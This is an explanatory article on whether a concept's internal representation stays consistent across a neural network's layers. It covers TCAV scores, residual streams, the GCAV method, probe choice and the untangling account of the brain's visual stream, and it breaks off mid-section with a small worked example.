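# Should a Concept's Internal Representation Stay Stable Across a Network's Layers?

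## What could it mean for a concept to be represented the same way at every layer?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. These lists are the network's activations, and interpretability research is largely an attempt to work out what they mean. Researchers often search them for concepts that people already have words for, such as "striped" or "this statement is false". They often find the same concept at many layers of one network, in versions that do not quite match. Some methods treat the mismatch as noise and force a single consistent representation, while others treat it as part of the computation.

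In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted simple detectors for "striped" to the activations at several layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The detectors were more than 96% accurate at every one of those layers, which is evidence that the network encodes stripes at all of them. They then tested, layer by layer, whether nudging the activations in the "striped" direction makes the network more confident that a picture shows a tiger. It did at layer4.1, near the end of the network, but at earlier layers they found no evidence with this test that "tiger" depends on stripes.

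In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) treat this kind of disagreement as a defect of the method and build a procedure to remove it. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the detectors pick up different components of the concept at different layers, so that each layer's test measures something slightly different. Judging between these views is hard without first saying what the layers should agree on.

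### Layers and the residual stream

In older designs each layer replaces the previous activations outright. ResNet-50 and the transformers behind today's language models add to them instead:

h′ = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector coming into the layer, F(h) is what the layer computes from it, and h′ is the vector going out. A transformer's final vector is therefore the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers have added (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A language model keeps one stream for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

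Each layer adds its output to the stream, so whatever it writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps to free up room. Room is scarce because a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With unlimited room, nothing would need erasing. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes theoretical constructions in which each layer writes only to coordinates that are still zero, so each value is written once and stays available to all later layers. In principle, then, a transformer can keep computing new things while its old codes stay unchanged. How far trained networks do this is an empirical question.

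### Probes, concept vectors and the TCAV score

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect a concept from the activations at one layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network, records the activation vector a each one produces at the chosen layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · a + b is positive for inputs with the concept and negative for the rest.

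Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a probe to define a direction for a concept. For "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept activation vector (CAV). Moving an activation along the CAV shifts it further towards the striped side.

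Finding a concept at a layer does not show that the network uses it. A classifier might encode the colour of the sky and ignore it when telling one breed of dog from another. To measure use, Kim and colleagues look at the network's raw output for a class (its logit) and ask how fast it rises as the activation moves along the concept vector v:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation that input x produces, h is the class's logit as a function of a, and the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each number in a. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

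Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the vector for "striped" in that layer is v = (0.6, 0.8). For five photographs of tigers, the gradients of the tiger logit are (2, 1), (1, −2), (−1, 3), (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 1). The dot products of these gradients with v are 2.0, −1.0, 1.8, 0.7 and −0.4. Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The score depends only on the signs, so the photograph with 0.7 contributes as much as the one with 2.0.

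Even a vector trained on random pictures gets a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures.

If everything after a layer is linear up to a constant, the gradient is the same for every input, so S(x) has the same sign for every tiger. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score of a given concept vector is then exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left out ResNet-50's last convolutional layer for this reason. The tiger score jumps at layer4.1, the block just before that layer, so some of the jump may come from how the score behaves near the output rather than from a change in how the network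 represents stripes.

### Four senses of "the same"

A concept can be stable across layers in at least four senses:

- *Same information*: it is possible to decode the concept at each layer, with whatever probe suits that layer.
- *Same direction*: one fixed vector or probe detects the concept at every layer.
- *Same effect*: adding the concept's vector at one layer changes the later computation exactly as adding its counterpart at another layer does.
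- *Same score*: a measure of the concept's importance, such as the TCAV score, comes out equal at every layer.

Stripes in ResNet-50 have the same information without the same score.

"Same information" is the least demanding of these. A layer cannot add information about the input that the layer before it lacked, a result called the data processing inequality. Yet Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the ImageNet classes fell almost without interruption through ResNet-50, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. The layers had rearranged the existing information until a linear classifier could pick it out. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump, which shows raw bytes as text. The hex dump holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Whether a concept is "present" at an early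 layer thus depends on how powerful a probe one allows.

A concept can have the same direction at two layers only if the layers have equal width. Transformer layers do, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on this when it treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the whole residual stream. ResNet-50's layer outputs change size three times. Its first block outputs 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 numbers and its last outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352, so no single vector fits both.

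A concept can remain readable from one layer to the next even if the direction that represents it changes. Suppose a toy network has two numbers per layer. Striped inputs produce the activation (1, 0) and plain ones (0, 0), and the next layer rotates every vector by a quarter turn, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 for striped inputs before the rotation. After the rotation, it outputs 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, the same as for plain inputs, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network had lost the concept. A new probe fitted after the rotation, with weights (0, 1), outputs 1 for striped inputs and 0 for plain ones.

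The rotation preserves the information but changes its direction. The effect and the score also stay the same if the concept vector rotates with the activations. A push along (1, 0) before the rotation then has the same consequences everywhere downstream as a push along (0, 1) after it. Nicolson and colleagues show that this holds for any linear layer, where a vector's counterpart is whatever the layer maps it to. In a residual network, the layer would have to write (−1, 1) to produce this rotation, with the −1 erasing the old copy and the 1 adding the new one.

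Such a step computes nothing about stripes. A tool that rotated the later activations back would give the same reading for both layers without hiding anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer behaves exactly as before if its residual stream is rotated together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. In theory, then, the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates are special in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Even so, a rotation between layers still computes nothing about stripes.

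Now suppose the layer keeps the old copy and writes a second one beside it, so that (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). The original probe works at both layers, and "same direction" holds. But suppose the rest of the network uses only the second number to compute the tiger logit. Before the layer, a push along (1, 0) raises the logit for every tiger, so the TCAV score is 1. After the layer, the same push changes only the old copy, which the rest of the network doesn't use, so the score is 0 even though the probe still detects the concept perfectly. The scores disagree because the direction stayed fixed, and switching to (1, 1) at the second layer would remove the disagreement.

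Both of these toy layers were linear, but real ones are not. ResNet-50 contains rectifiers, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a single "stripes" number has the values 2, 1, 0.5, −1 and −3 for five tiger photographs, the last two showing hardly any stripes, and the tiger logit equals that number after the rectifier. Before the rectifier, a tiny push upwards raises the logit for only the first three photographs, because the other two stay below zero, so the score is 0.6. After the rectifier, the same push raises the logit for all five, so the score is 1. A probe can find the stripes in the same direction before and after the rectifier, but the scores differ because stripes affect the logit only once there are enough of them. Averaging the two scores to 0.8 would hide that threshold.

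Nicolson and colleagues put this in general terms. Write f for the part of the network between two layers. The concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations at the two layers. If f is smooth, they prove, this can hold only when f is a linear map plus a constant and, at most, a periodic part that repeats exactly every v₁. A network could in principle contain such a part, but it would be a strange coincidence if its period matched somebody's "striped" vector. They also work through the rectifier separately and find that no consistent pair exists across it if activations can take any value. So "same effect", taken strictly, is more than one can expect of a network with non-linear layers. It may still hold approximately. Much of the dispute comes down to how far the change between real layers resembles the quarter turn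 and how far it resembles the rectifier.

Having the same score at every layer is a weaker requirement. Two layers can both score 0.6 because of different photographs, and the matching scores are then little evidence that the concept plays the same role in both.

### Where consistency can be imposed

He and colleagues impose consistency across layers on the explanation, after the image classifier has been trained. They compute an ordinary concept vector at each layer and compress these vectors to a common size, because the layers differ in width. Another model then pulls the vectors for one concept together and fuses them into a single global vector, which a decoder converts back into a version for each layer. The procedure's last training stage penalises variation in the TCAV score across layers, so it aims directly for equal scores. The classifier does not change, so the original activations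 can still be checked for anything the global vector leaves out.

Consistency can also be an assumption built into the tool used to read the network. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) multiplies the state at every layer of a language model by the matrix that normally converts only the final state into word scores, as though each layer were the last. The logit lens works this way, while the tuned lens relaxes the assumption by learning a correction for each layer. Here too, the network is unchanged, but a tool designed for one code can miss a concept written in another, as the fixed probe missed the rotated stripes.

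The most invasive option is to train the network itself to keep its representations stable. Concept bottleneck models, which He and colleagues mention among earlier approaches, do this only to a small extent. Their training forces one intermediate layer to represent a list of human-defined concepts, which fixes the meaning of that layer but leaves the others free. A developer could also penalise every change of code from one layer to the next. Going back to the activations would then be no safeguard, because the penalty would have altered them too, and possibly the computation that produces them.

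### Why want stability, and why not

The case for stability is mostly practical. If a concept scores 0.3 at one layer and 0.9 at another, an auditor can report whichever number they prefer, and testing every layer of a large network may be impractical. He et al. add that some layers give high scores to irrelevant concepts, such as "dotted" for zebras, and that a rule for choosing layers in one architecture may not work in another with a different depth. If the representation were the same at every layer, one tool would work on all of them, scores would be comparable, and nobody would have to defend an arbitrary choice of layer. The design of transformers also gives some reason to expect stability. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that additive updates preserve information and refine it step by step. If the updates did nothing else,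 a direction found in an early layer should still work in a late one.

However, the layers may exist to change the representation. Nobody would need a deep network if a linear classifier could read the answer off the input, and the falling probe error in ResNet-50 is what we would expect if the layers change the data into a more usable form. Kim and colleagues found that detectors for simple concepts such as colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved towards the end. They took this pattern as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports evidence from six composite tasks and four models that language models carry out the parts of a task one after another at different depths. Even He and colleagues, who set out to remove the inconsistency between layers, attribute it to early layers capturing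 edges and textures and later ones capturing meaning. If they are right about the cause, some of the variation that a global vector smooths away reflects that progression.

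## Do concept vectors from different layers agree, and what happens when they are made to?

Concept vectors from different layers disagree partly because of poor probes and noisy scores, and removing this disagreement can only help. They also disagree because the network processes the concept between layers, and removing that disagreement hides part of the computation. Much of the evidence on how these two causes combine comes from Nicolson and colleagues, who measured the disagreement, and He and colleagues, who trained a model to remove it.

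### What exact agreement requires

Nicolson and colleagues test for "same effect", the condition that

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every input, where f is the part of the network between the two layers and a₂ = f(a₁).

Their theorem about f follows in a few steps. The condition means that f(a₁ + v₁) − f(a₁) always equals v₂. Since v₂ is fixed, this difference cannot change as a₁ changes, so its derivative is zero and f′(a₁ + v₁) = f′(a₁). The slope of f therefore repeats with every step of v₁. Integrating gives

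f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where g is periodic along v₁, M is a matrix with Mv₁ = v₂, and b is a constant.

If g is constant along v₁, it repeats every v₁. It could also oscillate, like a sine wave, but it would be a strange coincidence for the period to match a concept vector. For example, with two activations (c, d) and v₁ = (1, 0), the map f(c, d) = (c, d²) is consistent, with v₂ = (1, 0), even though it is quadratic in d. Leaving oscillations aside, the theorem requires the network to treat this one concept linearly and independently of everything else, but the rest of the map between the two layers can be nonlinear.

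### How far real layers are from it

In practice it matters how far a network falls short of this condition. Nicolson and colleagues measure the shortfall with a consistency error, the distance between the two sides of the equation:

‖f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)‖

They typically scaled each push to 1% of the average activation length at its layer, to keep the altered activations within the range the network normally produces. For comparison, they estimated a lower bound on the error by using gradient descent to search for the v₂ with the smallest error for a given v₁. For an upper bound, they used vectors trained only on random pictures and vectors pointing in random directions.

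For "striped" near the end of ResNet-50, the ordinary concept vectors matched better than the random vectors and worse than the optimised ones, and even the optimised ones left some error. The search ended at nearly the same error from different starting points, so there is probably no better v₂.

The result separates two causes of disagreement. First, the shift f(a₁ + v₁) − a₂ differs from picture to picture, so even the best fixed v₂, which is a kind of average of those shifts, leaves some error. This error measures how much the effect of adding stripes depends on the rest of the picture, and no probe can remove it. Second, the later layer's probe found a different direction from that average, which gives the ordinary vectors additional error. A better probe might remove this additional error.

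Nicolson and colleagues also generated images that match a concept vector as strongly as possible. For "car", the images from early layers are full of box-like shapes and contain nothing recognisable as a car. Those from later layers show whole sections of cars. This is only a visual impression, but it fits their suspicion that vectors from different layers represent different components of one concept.

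The disagreement also appears in TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues also trained a small network on Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures that each contain four simple shapes in various colours and textures. The network's shape probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer they tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The stripes and tigers in ResNet-50 show a milder version of the same problem.

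The researchers wrote the rule for each class in Elements, which gives some basis for saying which layer is misleading. The definition of a solid red square doesn't involve a cross, so by the reasoning that Nicolson and colleagues apply to another class, the score for the cross should be low or not significant. This is evidence against the earlier layer's score, so at least some layers give misleading scores.

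Nicolson and colleagues measure how common such conflicts are by counting how many layers score above random vectors and how many score below them. Their layer consistency score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
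| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If a coin toss decided the direction of a concept's influence at each of eight layers, the mean would be about 0.27. The layers therefore agree on that direction much more often than not. Still, in about one case in seven on ImageNet, an auditor could get the opposite answer from a substantial minority of layers. The measure is also lenient because it ignores size, so scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as full agreement if random vectors score 0.5. The eight ImageNet layers all come from the later part of the network, so the figures provide little evidence about how early layers compare with late ones.

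Agreement across layers doesn't prove that the scores are right, either. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested it for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. Many of these concepts had consistent scores across layers. But the probes were at best 60–75% accurate, and only when trained against pictures labelled as lacking the feature instead of random pictures. With the labelled pictures, vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often more similar to each other than to anything else, probably because their probes shared the same negative examples. They concluded that neither set of medical vectors, whether trained against random or labelled pictures, could produce meaningful scores.

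The same classifier gave conflicting results for "ruler", a concept it may use as a shortcut because doctors sometimes photograph lesions next to rulers. The concept's influence was positive at layer3.4 and negative at layer4.2, although the probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Part of this conflict may be an artefact, since each concept vector at layer4.2 can only score 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers and withholding a conclusion if the results conflict.

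### A layer that combines two concepts

The consistency condition becomes easier to picture in a residual layer. Substituting f(h) = h + F(h) gives

h + v₁ + F(h + v₁) = h + F(h) + v₂

and therefore

F(h + v₁) − F(h) = v₂ − v₁ for every h.

The left side is the change in what the layer writes when the concept is added to the stream, and it has to be the same whatever else the stream contains. A layer could meet this condition while copying the concept, amplifying it, erasing it or moving it to other coordinates, but not while using it differently in different contexts.

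Take a stream with three coordinates. The first, c, is 1 if the picture contains stripes, and the second, d, is 1 if it contains orange fur. The third starts at zero, and the layer writes

F = ReLU(c + d − 1)

to it, where ReLU is the rectifier. The third coordinate becomes 1 only if both stripes and orange fur are present, so it works as a crude tiger detector.

| Picture | Before the layer | After the layer |
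|---|---|---|
| Plain, not orange | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Striped, not orange | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Plain, orange | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Striped, orange | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Adding stripes before the layer means adding v₁ = (1, 0, 0). This shifts the activation after the layer by (1, 0, 0) in a picture without orange fur and by (1, 0, 1) in a picture with orange fur, so no single v₂ equals both shifts. If half the pictures have orange fur, the average shift is (1, 0, 0.5), which is off by 0.5 for every picture. This kind of error remained after Nicolson and colleagues had optimised v₂.

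A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) reads stripes perfectly both before and after the layer. The concept keeps the same information and the same direction, and only "same effect" fails, because the layer combines stripes with fur colour to detect tigers. Restoring the same effect would require stopping the layer from combining the two, which would remove the tiger detector.

The example also shows that two layers can appear to agree or disagree depending only on how one fits the concept vector in the second. Suppose the tiger logit equals the third coordinate after the layer. Before the layer, a push towards stripes raises the logit for every tiger, so the TCAV score is 1. After the layer, one can fit a new concept vector to the four pictures in the table with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. This gives (1, 0, 0). Moving along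 this vector leaves the third coordinate unchanged, so the score drops to 0. Another common method subtracts the mean activation of the plain pictures from that of the striped ones, which gives (1, 0, 0.5). This vector also separates the two groups perfectly, but moving along it raises the third coordinate, so the score is 1.

### How the global vector works

He and colleagues presented the Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV) at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025. The method starts with ten ordinary concept vectors per concept at each layer. Each vector is trained on 50 pictures of the concept and 50 random pictures. Three training stages follow.

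The first stage brings the vectors to a common size. Each layer has its own autoencoder, made up of a small encoder network that compresses a vector and a small decoder network that restores it. The compressed version has 4,096 numbers for GoogleNet and MobileNetV2 and 2,048 for ResNet50V2. The training loss is 1 − cos(x, x̃), where x is the original concept vector and x̃ is the restored one, so the loss is 0 when the two point the same way.

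The second stage pulls the layers together by contrastive learning, which trains a network to place matching items close together and mismatched items far apart. For a compressed vector z, the match z⁺ is a vector for the same concept from another layer. The mismatches z⁻ are vectors from the same layer as z, trained to tell one set of random pictures from another. With τ as a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them, it is

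−log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

The loss is small when z is much closer to its match than to any mismatch. A second term, with three times the weight, penalises the network for turning a vector too far from its original direction. It may matter that the mismatches are random vectors and not other concepts, because nothing in the loss pushes "striped" away from "zigzagged".

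In the third stage, an attention model (a network that learns how much weight to give each of its inputs) fuses the aligned vectors into one global vector. The decoders from the first stage convert this vector back into a version for each layer, and He and colleagues compute a TCAV score s for each version. They train the fusion model to minimise

3 × Var(s₁, …, s_L) + 1 × (1 − cos(ṽ, v))

where L is the number of layers, ṽ is a layer's version of the global vector and v is the decoded vector that the layer had before fusion. The variance term penalises any difference between the layers' scores, and the cosine term keeps the result recognisably close to the original. Because a TCAV score counts signs, it does not change smoothly as the vector moves, so the training replaces the count with a smooth approximation that grows steeper over time.

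An ordinary concept vector depends only on activations. The variance term also uses images of the class being tested and the gradients of that class's logit, so the quantity that the global vector is later used to measure has already shaped it.

### What it does to the scores

He and colleagues tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the class "zebra", the means and standard deviations of the scores across layers changed as follows:

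| Network | Concept | Mean before | Mean after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogleNet | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogleNet | dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2 | dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
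| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

The scores became steadier in every row, most of all for dots on GoogleNet, where the deviation fell by more than 90%. The method changed little on ResNet50V2, where the layers differed least to begin with. The deviation also fell less for whole objects, from 0.176 to 0.098 for "car" in the class "cab" and from 0.132 to 0.102 for "bird" in "robin".

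He and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the pictures of dots so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resemble those of stripes. At that layer, the attack raised the ordinary score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 and the global vector's score from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global vector's score rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

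At GoogleNet's layer mixed4e, every concept tested for zebras gets a high score, including dots. Pooling several layers is a sensible protection against an outlier like this, but comparing the scores with those of random vectors at the same layer is simpler. If random vectors also score high at mixed4e, the high score for dots there means little, and we can ignore it without changing the scores at other layers.

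### Whether steadier scores are better scores

The main measure of success in these experiments is the spread of scores across layers, which the third stage trains the global vector to reduce. A smaller spread therefore shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the new scores describe the network better.

He and colleagues' variations on their method show that the steadiness of the scores depends heavily on the penalty. For stripes and zebras on GoogleNet, the deviation is 0.042 when the variance term has three times the weight of the cosine term. It rises to 0.172 when the weights are equal and 0.192 when the cosine term has three times the weight, close to the 0.185 for ordinary concept vectors. Alignment also helps, since leaving it out raises the deviation to 0.134. But alignment and fusion do not produce steady scores without a strong penalty. If the layers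 already shared one underlying "striped" vector, one would expect these two steps to achieve more by themselves.

He et al. also tried removing the terms that keep the vectors close to their originals. The scores then collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, which gives very low variance but no information about the concept, so they kept the terms. The final method is a compromise between an objective that favours uninformative scores and terms that counteract it, with the balance set by their weights.

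Removing the variance in a concept's scores across layers can erase useful information. In a four-layer network, one concept might have scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and another (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9). The first has no clear direction of influence at any layer. The second raises the class's logit for only a tenth of the pictures at the two early layers, but for nine tenths at the two late ones. Its role reverses between the second and third layers, and an auditor would want to know what caused this. Both sets of scores average 0.5, so a method that keeps the average and removes the variance reports (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both, making the two concepts indistinguishable. GCAV's variance term rewards the same flattening, although GCAV does not hold the average exactly fixed.

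This would be acceptable if the variation were known to be spurious. He and colleagues call high scores for dots and zigzags in zebras spurious because these patterns seem irrelevant to a person. But we have no record of what ImageNet classifiers use, and a network might well use something like a zigzag to recognise a zebra, whose stripes bend and meet. In any case, the results fit the claim poorly. On ResNet50V2, "striped" and "zigzagged" both score 0.597 after the treatment. On MobileNetV2, zigzags already led stripes by 0.017, and the treatment widened that lead to 0.028. GoogleNet is the favourable case, where the lead of stripes over zigzags widened from 0.136 to 0.196, though their lead over dots hardly changed, from 0.320 to 0.326.

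The "before" figures in these comparisons are plain averages over the layers. Anyone who wants a single number can therefore average the ordinary scores and report the deviation, instead of making the layers agree. For stripes on GoogleNet, that would be 0.783 with a deviation of 0.185. This requires no training or choice of layer, and the deviation shows that the layers disagree.

GCAV also leaves the auditor with some arbitrary choices. Across the settings that He and colleagues tried, the mean score of stripes for zebras on GoogleNet ranged from 0.510 to 0.841. Depending on the settings, an auditor could conclude that stripes hardly matter or that they matter a great deal. Auditors could all agree to use the default settings, but they could also agree to use the same layer without GCAV.

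### Finding the causes of disagreement

Several works from 2026 investigate the sources of the variation instead of penalising it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace part of it to the way TCAV counts signs. More example pictures make a concept vector more stable. But if a concept has almost no influence on a class, its sensitivity is close to zero, and tiny errors in the vector still determine whether the sensitivity counts as positive, so the score stays as unpredictable as a coin toss however much data one collects. Two layers could disagree about a neutral concept by chance alone.

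Schnoor and colleagues replace TCAV's yes-or-no count for each photograph with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two runs estimate one photograph's sensitivity as +0.02 and −0.02. TCAV counts it as 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. With α = 5, the smooth version counts it as 0.54 and 0.46, while a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.5 still counts as 0.99. This reduces the effect of noise near zero without forcing the layers to agree, so a strong reversal between two layers would remain visible.

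Aslam and colleagues put much of the blame on the probe. They compared support vector machines with the difference between mean activations, the same two methods that gave opposite scores in the tiger example. They measured how well each layer's scores agree with those at the network's second-to-last layer, as 1 minus the average gap between the scores. These are their results for ResNet-50, with the layers in order from late to early:

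| Layer | Melanoma, mean difference | Melanoma, support vector machine | ImageNet, mean difference | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| layer3.5 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

For melanoma, changing the probe removes most of the disagreement, which suggests that much of it came from the probe rather than the network. On ImageNet the same change lowers agreement, and agreement falls steeply towards the earlier layers with either probe. Any one vector scores either 0 or 1 at the second-to-last layer, so a layer that scored 0.5 on everything would have an agreement of about 0.5. Both probes fall below that at layer3.4, which means that their scores there lean towards the opposite of the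 second-to-last layer's. The ImageNet test covers only stripes and a few animals, so it may not be typical. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the mean difference yields worse vectors on such a complex dataset, and they recommend support vector machines there, citing the higher agreement. That argument has the same weakness as GCAV's evaluation, since a probe can agree with the last layers and still be wrong.

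Their practical advice is more cautious. They use the second-to-last layer as a stand-in only for the final block of the network, where scores mostly agree, and warn that it becomes less reliable for earlier layers.

He and colleagues also complain that scores from different layers are not comparable. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, share this complaint but solve it by giving all layers a common unit. Their method looks for combinations of concepts and combinations of activations that vary together. It estimates what share of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. At every layer, these shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1. A concept's share can therefore be compared across layers, though it may still differ from one layer to the next.

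To test the method on a case where they knew part of the answer, Rane and colleagues pasted the image of a microscope lens into 40% of the melanoma pictures used to train a skin-cancer classifier, which learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They trained a second classifier without the lens. When shown pictures with the lens, both networks encoded it in their early layers. The lens's share then fell away about four layers before the output in the network trained without it, but remained large all the way to the prediction in the network trained with it.

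In this experiment, the difference between layers is the finding. The early layers alone would suggest that both networks rely on the lens, and a single value for all layers could not show that one network encodes the lens early and then discards it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through the whole network rather than reading any single layer. The experiment does not test GCAV directly, because a share of variation measures how prominently a layer encodes a concept, while a TCAV score measures how the output responds to it. The method is also observational and can miss concepts that a layer encodes non-linearly. But unlike in the zebra experiments, the researchers know which network uses the concept.

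The same method suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans was mostly recognising their sex. The share explained by sex grew steadily from the first layer to the output. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the original network had been using sex as a shortcut.

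*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a new type of model, designed so that a concept's contribution to the logit can be traced from any layer. This removes the need to reconcile separate scores, but it does not help anyone who has to audit an existing network.

TCAV also has problems unrelated to layers. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known skin feature, using pairs of pictures matched on six other features. TCAV identified the right feature in 11 of them but failed for all four vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Pairs of their classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training had concept rankings with an average correlation of just 0.318. A rival method uses an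 image generator to change a feature in the picture and records how the logit responds, so it needs no choice of layer. It identified the right feature in all 16, although changing one feature often changed others.

Controls like these would allow a fair test of the global vector. If it identified the right feature in more than 11 of the 16 classifiers, the variation it removes would look more like noise. If it did no better, or failed to separate features that the individual layers' vectors had separated, making it stable would have reduced its accuracy.

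## How does the brain's visual system change the form of what it passes on?

Primates also recognise objects in stages, and neuroscientists have recorded from several of these stages while animals looked at the same pictures. Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and then through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal (IT) cortex. This chain is called the ventral stream. Each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, much of IT is responding differently to different images, according to DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*

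Brain areas contain different neurons in different numbers, so unlike the layers of a transformer, they have no shared coordinates. To apply a decoder trained on V1 to IT, a researcher must first decide which neurons correspond. Most of the evidence from the brain therefore concerns "same information", especially how much of it a linear decoder can read. Only one of the experiments below tests "same direction".

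### Untangling

A car produces a different pattern of activity in the retina whenever it moves, turns or passes into shade. Each pattern can be treated as a point in a space where each neuron's response is one coordinate, and all the patterns from one car form a curved surface called an object manifold. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. A linear decoder, like the linear probes used on artificial neural networks, divides the space with a flat boundary, which cannot separate surfaces tangled in this way.

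DiCarlo and Cox proposed in 2007 that each area of the ventral stream flattens the surfaces and moves them a little further apart, until a flat boundary can separate them in IT. They called this untangling. DiCarlo and colleagues stress that this only reformats information already in the retina, much as the layers of ResNet-50 rearrange information already in the photograph.

A retina with two receptors can illustrate this. Each receptor is either dark (0) or bright (1), and the "object" is an edge, which is present when the receptors differ. An edge therefore produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), while a uniform surface produces (0, 0) or (1, 1). To detect edges, a linear decoder w₁a + w₂b + c, where a and b are the receptor values, would have to be positive for both edges and negative for both uniform surfaces. But its outputs for the two edges add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its outputs for the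 two uniform surfaces. This sum would have to be both positive and negative, so no such decoder exists.

Now suppose that the next area has two neurons, which compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a):

| Pattern | Receptors | Next area |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, left side bright | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Edge, right side bright | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Uniform, dark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Uniform, bright | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

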